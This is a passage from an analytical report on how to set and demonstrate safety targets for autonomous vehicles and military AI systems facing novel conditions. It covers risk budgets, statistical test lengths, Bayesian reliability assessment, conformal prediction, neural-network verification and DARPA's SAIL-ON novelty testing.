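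Cost-benefit tests also set no upper limit on the risk to any one person. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* adds such limits as guidelines. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. HSE would not usually ask for further reductions when the yearly risk is below 1 in a million. The test of reasonable practicability applies mainly between these limits. HSE warns that fixed limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, and that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war.

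HSE also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, because society minds one accident with ten deaths more than ten accidents with one death each. This matters for fleets because a thousand vehicles with the same software may all make the same mistake at a strange road sign on the same morning, whereas human drivers will react in many ways.

### At least as good as a competent human

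British law already holds human drivers to a "careful and competent" standard, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes. The law reform bodies that advised on automated vehicles considered three human standards, listed in the UK government's consultation: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver.

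Average driver performance is the weakest standard for handling novel situations. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could beat it just by avoiding impairment and distraction, while still handling an overturned lorry worse than any sober adult. RoSPA, a British accident prevention charity, similarly warned that aggregate comparisons with human drivers risk masking important differences. CIHT (2026), the professional body for British highway engineers, argued that automated vehicles should do more than match careful and competent drivers. The government prefers to keep the careful and competent standard, partly because nobody has defined a higher one.

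The Department of Defense guidebook recommends a similar benchmark for military systems, based on the proficiency standards that operators already have to meet. It notes that a relevant standard may not exist. For example, no human has ever steered 100 drones at once. Tests designed for humans also leave out abilities that examiners take for granted. A driving examiner has no reason to check whether a candidate can recognise a horse, because almost everyone can.

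Crash statistics cannot provide a human benchmark for novel conditions, but a developer can obtain one by testing people in those conditions. Suppose 200 qualified drivers go through simulated scenes that are missing from the vehicle's training data, such as a mattress sliding off a van, and 190 of them avoid a collision. The regulator could then require the vehicle to avoid a collision in at least 95 per cent of such scenes, using ones its developer has not seen. This would be a demanding test, because many scenes that are new to the software will be familiar to the drivers.

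### A net reduction in harm, and the cost of delay

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also requires the safety principles to aim for roads that are safer with automated vehicles than without them. The government has declined to set a numerical target for this, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. Early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, and collision records arrive too late to help with the decision to authorise a vehicle.

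People object to strict standards because the delay can cause more deaths than the standards prevent. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region, and automated cars would kill 80 if they did all the driving. A regulator who requires another year of work in effect accepts 20 extra deaths. The UK government uses a version of this argument when it says that a standard higher than "careful and competent" would delay the expected safety benefits.

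The strength of the argument depends on what the year of delay would achieve. If the extra work would cut deaths from 80 to 60 a year, but developers could do the same work with the cars already on the road, the delay would gain nothing. If the improvement would happen only under pressure from the regulator, one year of better cars would save as many lives as the delay had lost. The number of lives lost also depends on the size of the fleet. New vehicles usually start with a tiny share of the traffic, and at 1 per cent the delay would lead to 0.2 extra deaths rather than 20. Novelty raises a more serious problem, because the figure of 80 comes from conditions that someone has tested or driven through. If it leaves out a rare condition that makes every car fail at once, the true figure could be higher than 100.

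Autonomous cars can also reduce total deaths while shifting risk from one group to another. If they saved 25 drivers but killed five more users of unusual mobility scooters, they would still save 20 lives overall. People who look unlike those in the training data are the most likely to bear the risk of novelty, so the draft British principle against disproportionately increasing risk to any group of road users is an important check.

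The Pentagon has argued against delay more bluntly. It issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reports that the memo told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Defense Secretary Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers the department now treats as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

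Some systems should be deployed before further robustness testing is done. Suppose one drone a month gets through a base's defences and kills someone, and a new interceptor would stop 80 per cent of them. Delaying the interceptor for six more months of testing would lead to about five deaths it could have prevented. If the tests would cut the chance of shooting down a friendly helicopter with four people aboard from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, they would save about a third of a life on average. The commander should deploy the interceptor now, and perhaps switch it off when helicopters are due.

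But the memo states a general rule, and the balance of lives saved and lost differs for each weapon. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the department adopts technology, not by reliability or performance. If so, nobody would be collecting the figures needed to tell whether speed was saving lives in a given case. Gallego also asked Hegseth how he would offset any change that limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force, a loss that a count of lives would not include.

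### What the law adds for weapons

A weapon that saves lives overall may still be unlawful. Two rules of the law of war matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break such rules in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026). The paper separates this legal review, in which lawyers consider whether forces could use the weapon lawfully, from the senior review under Directive 3000.09 and from testing, which establishes what the weapon can do.

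Both rules require someone to foresee the weapon's effects. For example, a commander might send a drone to hunt rocket launchers in a valley where it will pass 20 civilian vehicles. Tests show that it mistakes a familiar civilian vehicle for a launcher once in 1,000 times, but two of the 20 are farm machines of a kind missing from the tests. If the drone handles these machines as well as the other vehicles, it will wrongly attack an average of 0.02 vehicles per mission. If it attacks half of the unfamiliar machines, the average is about one. The commander can direct the drone at military targets in the first case, but in the second it will typically hit a farmer. A reviewer who cannot tell which case applies has no sound basis for approving the drone in that valley.

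The reviewer does not need a perfect weapon, or even a forecast of every attack. A bound on how the drone behaves around unfamiliar vehicles would help, as would restricting it to areas without civilian traffic. To judge proportionality, the reviewer also needs an estimate of how often the drone will fail to notice people standing beside a genuine launcher.

Legal review sets a minimum that no military benefit can override, but it is a poor guide to how reliable a weapon should be. A drone that crashes harmlessly on half its missions may be lawful but useless. Approval also goes out of date quickly. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing can take longer than a company needs to produce the next version of a model, and that small changes in the training data can shift its behaviour considerably. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review runs alongside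 development. This should catch problems earlier, but advisers whom a company consults at its own discretion cannot replace an independent reviewer, and each new version still needs evidence.

### From grounds to a target

The grounds fit together reasonably well if the law and the limits on individual risk come first, and the others decide how much further to go. Take the uncrewed supply truck, now confined to a fenced road between two depots. A failure means that the truck hits something or leaves the road. The person most at risk is a guard at the gate, who sees 500 missions a year, and one failure in 50 would kill the guard. With one failure in 10,000 missions, the guard's yearly risk of death is

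500 × (1 / 10,000) × (1 / 50) = 1 in 1,000.

This is HSE's upper limit for workers, so one in 10,000 is the loosest target the army could defend on that ground, and the army should do better where it reasonably can. The target would have to be ten times stricter for a member of the public who lived by the gate and faced the same exposure.

### The risk budget

The target has to cover familiar and novel conditions together. A simple budget divides it between them:

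P(failure) = (1 − q)p + q[(1 − d)f + dm]

- q is the novelty rate, here the probability that a mission meets a novel condition.
- p is the probability of failure in known conditions.
- d is the detection rate, the share of novel conditions that the truck recognises as novel.
- f is the probability of failure when the truck misses the novelty and carries on.
- m is the probability of failure after the truck detects the novelty and switches to its fallback, such as a controlled stop.

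Suppose p is 0.00002, f is 0.5 and m is 0.01. If one mission in 1,000 meets a novel condition, known conditions use up about 0.00002 of the target of 0.0001. That leaves 0.00008 for novelty. Dividing by q shows that the truck may fail in about 8 per cent of novel conditions. Solving for d gives

d ≥ (0.5 − 0.080) / (0.5 − 0.01) = 0.857,

so the truck must detect at least 85.7 per cent of them. The requirement tightens quickly as the novelty rate rises.

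| Novelty rate per mission | Failures allowed in novel conditions | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.0% | 85.7% |
| 0.002 | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.005 | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | None is enough |

In the last row, the truck is allowed to fail in only 0.8 per cent of novel conditions, but the fallback itself fails in 1 per cent. Even a perfect detector would leave the total at 1.2 failures per 10,000 missions, so the army has to shrink the domain or improve the fallback. A detection rate of 98.8 per cent would be enough if the army either halved the novelty rate to 0.005 or kept it at 0.01 and cut the fallback's failures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500.

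The budget also shows when more work on familiar conditions brings little benefit. With q at 0.001, making the truck ten times more reliable in known conditions only lowers the detection rate it needs from 85.7 to 82.0 per cent. A team that spends another year improving performance on ordinary roads may hardly reduce the total risk.

On the open supply route, where nearly one trip in five meets a surprise, judging by the trial log, the same truck would fail about 18 times in 10,000 missions even with perfect detection. The log includes every unfamiliar type of encounter, even harmless ones, so this comparison is valid only if the analyst uses the same definition of novelty for q, d, f and m. If most surprises are harmless, such as an oddly coloured goat, f might average only 0.01. Stopping would then be no safer than carrying on, and the detector would need to separate dangerous novelty from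 the rest.

### What the budget leaves out

The formula has no term for false alarms. If the truck switches to its fallback for no reason on one mission in 100, and the fallback fails one time in 100, false alarms alone cause one failure in 10,000 missions, which is the entire target. A controlled stop on a clear road may be safer than a stop in front of a strange object, but the team has to show that it is.

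The value of f is the hardest to defend, because nobody has tested the conditions it describes. An assessor who follows the FAA's approach to missing data would set it to 1. At a novelty rate of 0.001, the truck would then need to detect 92.9 per cent of novel conditions. An assessor who treated q the same way would assume novelty on every mission, and the fallback alone would have to meet the whole target, with no more than one failure in 10,000 uses.

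The detector and the fallback may also fail together. If the truck uses the same camera to recognise a dust storm and to find a safe place to stop, m will be much worse in dust than on average.

An enemy who learns which obstacles the truck fails to detect can put one on the road every night, so the team can no longer estimate the rate q from a log. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events in its analysis for civil aircraft. A military team cannot exclude it, and should run a separate budget that assumes the enemy uses its most effective tactic on every mission.

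### Writing a requirement that someone can test

The Department of Defense guidebook describes engineers trying to write a requirement for a robot arm that must avoid objects while it grasps a tool. Forbidding the arm to touch any object would contradict the requirement to grasp the tool, and a list of objects to avoid cannot include everything that might enter the workspace. Teams often delete the requirement as untestable, which leaves the designer with little to work from.

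A list of objects fails when the system meets one that isn't on it. Describing objects by the physical properties that matter, such as size and solidity, avoids this problem. The guidebook also recommends stating what the system should achieve but not how, requiring only the minimum capability the mission needs, and recording the assumptions.

An untestable requirement for the depot truck would be: "The truck shall respond safely to unexpected obstacles." A developer and an evaluator could argue about every word of it. Here is a version that they could test:

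"This requirement applies on the fenced depot road, in dry daylight, at up to 40 km/h. When a stationary solid object at least 30 cm high, of a type absent from the training data, blocks the lane, the truck shall begin its fallback stop within 1.5 seconds of the object coming into clear view at 60 metres. It shall do so in at least 90 per cent of encounters. The evaluator shall demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence on an independent test set."

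| Part | Wording | Problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Fenced road, dry daylight, up to 40 km/h | The developer could test only at walking pace |
| Type of novelty | Solid, 30 cm or higher, absent from the training data | Familiar crates would count as unexpected obstacles |
| Measure | Beginning the fallback stop | "Safely" could mean stopping, swerving or sounding the horn |
| Threshold | 90 per cent of encounters | One success might pass the truck, or one failure reject it |
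| Time limit | 1.5 seconds | The truck could react too late to stop |
| Confidence | 95 per cent, on an independent test set | Nine successes in ten trials would seem sufficient |

The numbers should come from the budget and from physics. The 90 per cent threshold adds some margin to the required 85.7 per cent. At 40 km/h, the truck travels about 17 metres in 1.5 seconds and needs another 21 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, so it should stop more than 20 metres short of the object. Statistical confidence matters because a truck that detects only 61 per cent of such objects would still succeed in at least nine out of ten trials in about one of every 20 sets of ten.

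This requirement cannot cover the whole budget by itself. A truck that stopped for every shadow would meet it, so a second requirement is needed to limit false alarms. With 90 per cent detection, the budget allows about one false alarm in 500 missions. Another requirement should limit the fallback to one failure in 100 uses, and moving objects, bad weather and damaged sensors need their own requirements.

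The document should also record the novelty rate behind these figures and name whoever must check it in service. If part of the fence comes down and the rate rises from one mission in 1,000 to one in 300, the truck will need to detect 97 per cent of novel conditions, and a truck that only just passed at 90 per cent will no longer be safe enough.

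## What ordinary testing and proof can show about unseen conditions

The depot truck must begin a stop for at least 90 per cent of unfamiliar objects, and trials must demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence. A short formula gives the number of trials needed. It also shows why testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. The formula is valid only if the tests resemble the conditions of use, which is uncertain when those conditions are novel.

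### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of trials, independently each time. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, a tester makes n large enough that a system as bad as p would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

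rounded up. At 95 per cent confidence and for small p, this is about 3 / p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 trials |
| 1 per cent | 299 trials |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 trials |
| One in a billion per hour | About 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

The depot truck therefore needs 29 successes in a row. A truck that detects 95 per cent of the objects, which is better than required, would pass only 23 per cent of the time. If the evaluator plans 46 trials and allows one failure, the same truck passes 32 per cent of the time. A developer who wants to pass reliably needs either a much better truck or a much longer test.

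The 95 per cent means that a truck right at the limit would fail the test 95 per cent of the time, not that a truck which passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

### Why the strictest targets are out of reach

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

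Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input was 98 per cent after one fix and 0.08 per cent after six. If that trend continued, the developer would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faster testing helps only slow systems. For a program that handles one input a minute, tested at 1,000 times normal speed, finding the last bug would still take 42 years.

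Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, they should put the chance of another t hours without failure at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another million is about 0.1 per cent.

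Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths. Reported crashes are much easier to measure because they are more common. They happen 190 times per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a driverless car does at least as well.

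Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo's published city totals add up to about 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's distance. But their test also requires no deaths and a constant failure rate, and Waymo changed its software and its cities over those miles.

Waymo's record is more useful for crashes that happen often enough to measure their rate. The company reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95 per cent reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. An independent study of about 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. These figures are strong evidence about average safety on the roads where the cars already drive. Quartz (2026) notes that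 those are all pre-mapped urban roads, so the figures are weaker evidence about safety elsewhere.

Simulation can supply far more hours of testing than any fleet. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that very long simulated tests shift the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever judges the results. They also deny ever setting one numerical limit for all software. How much a tester can show depends on the system and on what else is known about it.

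### Adding what engineers knew before the test

The main reply to the infeasibility argument is that testers usually have some prior opinion about the system. Engineers may have checked a design line by line, or built ten similar ones that worked. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify one in that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports and finds the least favourable prior consistent with them.

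Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied CBI to driverless cars. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a car already meets an ambitious goal, ε, and wants confidence c that its death rate is below a looser limit, p. In the worst case, the car either only just meets the goal, with probability θ, or only just breaks the limit. Bayes' theorem then gives the number of miles without a death as approximately

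n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and ε to a hundredth of it. Their results for 10 and 90 per cent prior confidence are in the table, and the other two rows follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
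| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | None |

CBI cuts Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles by three-quarters for an assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident. It saves almost nothing for one who starts at 50 per cent, and it requires more driving for one who starts lower. In the last row the assessor starts with the required 95 per cent confidence, so the cars need no road test. That is logically correct, but the conclusion then depends heavily on where the 95 per cent came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from using conventional methods to verify a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car.

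Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) also requires more miles after a failure than a less conservative Bayesian analysis does. If one death has occurred, an assessor using CBI with 90 per cent prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to show a limit of about four deaths per billion miles. A Bayesian who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion.

More recent work confirms that cautious assumptions can require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. To show a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46 demands, an assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without failure. An assessor who will commit to only a few features of that prior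 needs between 39,000 and 47,000. With some sets of weak beliefs, no run of successes after a single failure is long enough to support the claim.

Where engineers have good reason to think that software contains no faults at all, CBI gives much better results. If P is the probability that it has none, and x is its failure rate per hour if it does have some, Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, gives the chance of surviving n hours as

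P + (1 − P)(1 − x)ⁿ.

However long a system runs, its chance of surviving without failure never falls below the probability that it has no faults. Suppose that probability was judged to be 90 per cent before the system entered service, and the system has since run for 10,000 hours without failing. Even under the least favourable assumption about how often it would fail if it did have faults, its chance of surviving another 100,000 hours is about 93 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who had no prior opinion, would put that chance at 9 per cent.

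Bloomfield and Rushby use this tenfold gain for what they call bootstrapping. A regulator first approves a small fleet for a year, which may need only 10,000 hours of testing. That year's experience then supports approval of a larger fleet for the next year. They warn that systems with learned components may not be eligible, because traditional assurance does not suit such systems. CBI is therefore better suited to a simple guard around a learned component than to the component itself.

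### What representative testing shows about novelty

Ordinary testing can support a numerical claim about unseen conditions if the trials are a random sample of real use. New conditions then turn up in the trials as often as they do in real use, so the overall bound on the failure rate includes them.

The supply truck on its open route has a log of 10,000 encounters and an estimated 0.4 per cent chance that the next one is of an unseen type. If none of the 10,000 ended in failure, then with 95 per cent confidence the truck fails in at most 0.03 per cent of encounters. Even if every failure involved an unseen type, the truck would fail in at most 0.03 / 0.4, or 7.5 per cent, of encounters with unseen types. If the unseen share is really 0.22 per cent, the low end of its interval, the limit is about 14 per cent.

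So the army can say something useful about conditions it has never met and can't list, taken as a group, but it still knows nothing about any particular one. Its conclusion about the group could hold even if the truck failed every time it met an escaped horse, as long as escaped horses are rare enough.

The claim also requires the trials to be independent, and successive camera frames from one drive are not independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends CBI to systems whose chance of failing depends on whether they have just failed. According to Salako and Muhammad, even small departures from independence can change the results significantly. Counting each trip as one trial removes the dependence within trips, but not the dependence between trips on the same day.

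### How a shift voids a valid bound

The deeper problem is that all these calculations assume tests drawn from the conditions of use, and those conditions can change after the test.

Suppose a delivery robot's obstacle detector goes through 2,995 random encounters in summer without a miss. Its maker claims, with 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate below 0.1 per cent. Unknown to the maker, the detector misses one obstacle in 10,000 by day and one in 50 at dusk. Only 1 per cent of the summer encounters happen at dusk, so the overall miss rate is

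0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.03 per cent,

and the claim is true. In winter, 30 per cent of encounters happen at dusk, and the miss rate becomes

0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.6 per cent,

six times the limit. The software is the same, and the robot has met nothing new. Only the mix has changed.

The maker could have protected itself by calculating a separate bound for each condition. The summer log contains about 30 encounters at dusk, which show only that the miss rate at dusk is below about 10 per cent. With the winter mix of conditions, the overall limit is roughly 3 per cent. This limit is loose, but the data support it, and the maker can use the separate bounds to decide where to test next.

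Separate bounds don't help with a condition that is missing from the log. If snow affects 0.4 per cent of winter encounters and nobody has tested the robot in snow, then in the worst case it misses every obstacle there. This adds 0.4 percentage points to the limit, which testing in dry weather can't remove. The risk budget therefore needs a separate figure for failures in novel conditions.

A software update has a similar effect. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more driving is needed to carry evidence over to a new version or a new city. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and the assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver in another. If the assessor is certain that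 the new city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the car needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80 per cent it needs 170 million.

Performance sometimes carries over to new conditions. Waymo (2026) reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with airbag deployments than human drivers over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a city with its own road layouts and traffic patterns. But this result was measured in Atlanta, not predicted from driving in other cities. The distance is also too short to settle whether the cars have fewer severe crashes. A typical human driver would have about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over that distance, so a car with the same crash rate would have a 30 per cent chance of having none.

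### Generalisation bounds and conformal prediction

The generalisation bound in EASA's learning assurance, which uses fresh test images, rests on the same assumption about the source of the tests.

Developers would like to have such a bound without setting aside test data, using only the images they trained on. The bound then has to allow for every network that training might have produced, because training picks the one that fits best. With H possible networks and n images, the margin added to the measured error rate at confidence 1 − δ becomes

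√((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A small network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With 100,000 training images, the margin is more than 1,000 percentage points, so the bound gives no information about the error rate. Newer methods count only networks that have a short compressed description, which can bring the margin below 100 points. For certification, a separate test set is still simpler and gives a much tighter bound. None of these bounds applies to images from a new source.

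Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about individual outputs. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the object ahead. The developer takes 999 objects the network was not trained on, measures the true distances with a laser, and sorts the network's errors by size. If the 950th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the system reports each new distance as the estimate plus or minus 1.8 metres. For a new object from the same source, the true distance will lie in that range with a probability of at least 95 per cent, because the new error is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking of all 1,000 errors. The developer doesn't need to know how the network works.

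The guarantee applies only to the average over all objects. If 5 per cent of them are people, the range could be wrong for every person and right for everything else. The guarantee also fails when the source of the data changes. In fog, errors of 6 metres may be common, but the system will still report 1.8 metres.

There are two main repairs. If the developer knows how the mix of conditions has changed, it can reweight the calibration examples to match. An adaptive version widens the range after each mistake and narrows it after each success, which keeps the long-run share of ranges that contain the true distance near 95 per cent, even under shifts that nobody predicted. The system has to learn the true distance soon after each estimate, as a car approaching a wall can. But the range widens only after an error, so this method is of little use where the first error kills someone.

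### Covering combinations

Coverage measures show which conditions the tests included, but they don't estimate a failure rate. Covering every pair of settings takes few tests, because a scene with ten factors contains 45 pairs. If each factor has five settings, a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include all 1,125 pairs, and a few hundred can include every combination of three settings.

The evidence for testing combinations of a few conditions comes from conventional software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that most of the failures they studied depended on one or two factors, and none on more than six. If a program always fails when fog and a ford occur together, one test scene with both will reveal the failure.

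A learned detector may fail in only one in ten scenes of fog at a ford, depending on the exact image. By the formula for failure-free tests, a tester then needs 29 such scenes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Testing each pair of conditions in only one scene therefore gives much weaker evidence for a network than for ordinary code. It also covers only the factors someone listed.

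Some researchers measure coverage inside the network, for example as the share of its artificial neurons that the test images activate. This imitates checking that tests have run every line of a program. But unlike most lines of code, a single neuron often has no purpose that a tester can look up, so activating it shows little about which situations the tests have covered.

### Proofs about neural networks

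Formal verification can go further than any test, because a proof covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody has tried. Many neural networks are built from units that either pass a value on or output zero. For any given combination of on and off units, the whole network is a linear formula that a computer can check. But a network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verification tools avoid checking most of them by calculating limits on each unit's value. These limits often show that a unit must be on or off throughout the range, so the tools only have to consider both possibilities for the remaining units.

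In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues used proof to check an aircraft collision avoidance system made up of 45 neural networks with 300 units each. Every network took five numbers as input, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft. For nearly all the networks, they proved that when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the network never reports that the path is clear. Proofs like this address one kind of novelty, a new combination of familiar factors, because they cover every combination of speed and distance in the specified range, however rare.

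For cameras, the tools usually prove only that no small change to a given picture alters the network's answer. They can now handle much larger networks than in 2017. The 2022 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The tasks ranged from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel slightly. In general, the larger the network, the smaller the range of inputs for which a tool can finish the proof.

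A proof applies only to the inputs defined in the property being proved, which limits what it can show about novel conditions. Suppose a tool proves that the truck's detector gives the same answer for every picture within 1 per cent brightness of a photograph of an empty road. The proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but none of them shows a mattress on the road, because changes that small can't add one. Nobody has written a formula for "every picture that contains a solid obstacle", so nobody can prove that the detector would find the obstacle in every such picture.

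More generally, Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. If the radar measures the other aircraft as 2 kilometres farther away than it is, the proof about the collision avoidance network still holds, but the aircraft may collide. Proofs are most useful where the inputs are a few measured physical quantities and something else checks the measurements.

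### Models that pass the same test and behave differently

Even a fair test may not show which rule a network has learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start the training. The classifiers scored almost the same on held-out images from the original source, but their scores varied much more on images with altered contrast or coarser pixels. The same happened with networks that diagnose eye disease when the scans came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

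Testing in one set of conditions can't show how a system will perform in others. Suppose two obstacle detectors both find 99 per cent of obstacles in dry daylight, but one has learned to recognise solid shapes and the other the shadows they cast. Every obstacle in the training and test data has a shadow, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish the two detectors. Under heavy cloud, the first might find 97 per cent of obstacles and the second 60 per cent, even though all the bounds calculated for both in daylight were correct for those conditions.

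This weakens the prior beliefs that CBI depends on. A retrained detector may have learned a different rule from the old one, even if the data and training procedure are the same and the test score has gone up. An engineer who is 99 per cent sure, for those reasons, that the new version is no worse may therefore be overconfident. Retraining should count as a larger change than the test scores suggest.

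Developers can check for the problem by training several versions of a model and comparing their outputs on altered data. Where the versions disagree, at least one must be wrong, and the ordinary test data did not determine the answer. Agreement is harder to interpret, because every version may have learned to rely on the same misleading cue, such as shadows.

The other approach is to find out how the system makes its decisions. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), written for the American defence department, argues that testers can't draw conclusions about untested scenarios from a black box. It recommends that testers have rights to the decision software and its data, and that they build and check a model of what drives the system's choices. For the two detectors, a tester could spend an afternoon digitally removing shadows from the test pictures to see which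 detector stopped working, but would first have to suspect that shadows mattered.

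## Testing with deliberately introduced novelty

Testers can also look for weaknesses they do not yet suspect. Someone other than the developer changes the conditions without warning, then measures whether the system detects the change and how well it performs afterward.

The fullest example is SAIL-ON, a research programme that DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticised research in which the people building a system also invent the novelties that test it. Developers have already anticipated any novelty they invent, so a good result on it is weak evidence that the system can handle real surprises.

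DARPA therefore put a firewall between the ten teams that built agents and the six that evaluated them (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to open-world AI*). The evaluators wrote novelty generators, programs that alter a familiar task such as Monopoly, the video game Angry Birds or image recognition. Each agent had to work on several tasks, so its developers could not prepare for just one.

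### Eight types of novelty

By the end of the programme, the teams had reduced DARPA's original nine kinds of novelty to eight. The chess examples below come from Holder and colleagues, and the last column applies the same types to the supply truck.

| Type | In chess | For the supply truck |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | A mattress lies in the lane |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening | Delivery robots start using the road |
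| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | Guards signal with torches, not flags |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting places | The entry and exit lanes swap sides |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the capturer one | Wet dust sticks to the camera |
| Environments | All pieces advance one square every three turns | A strong crosswind blows along the whole route |
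| Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type | Guards try to stop every truck for inspection |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | A drain under the road collapses after rain |

The list is a useful check on a test plan. A team that has tried 30 strange objects has covered only the first row.

A seemingly small change can matter a great deal. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) gives an example from a Monopoly novelty generator. Players may build on a property only when they own every property of its colour. If the generator gives Boardwalk a colour of its own, a player who buys it can build at once. Changing both properties in Boardwalk's group to the same new colour hardly affects play.

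Evaluators must also ensure that the agent cannot avoid the novelty. In *NovPhy*, a set of tests based on Angry Birds, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) compare unavoidable novelty to a slippery floor in a bowling alley, which every ball must cross to reach the pins. If an autonomous truck can avoid a mattress in the road by taking another route, a successful trip is no evidence that it can handle mattresses.

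### The test protocol

Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, set out the procedure:

1. The agent trains only on the normal task.
2. A trial begins with a run of normal episodes, such as games or levels. The agent does not know how many there will be.
3. The evaluator introduces one novelty without announcing it and keeps it in place until the trial ends.
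4. After each episode, the evaluator records the agent's score and how probable the agent thinks it is that something has changed. The agent raises an alarm when that probability passes a threshold it has declared.
5. A conventional agent, the baseline, does the same task for comparison.
6. The evaluator resets the agent's memory and runs another trial.

Langley recommends introducing the novelty at random times, so that agents cannot learn when to expect it.

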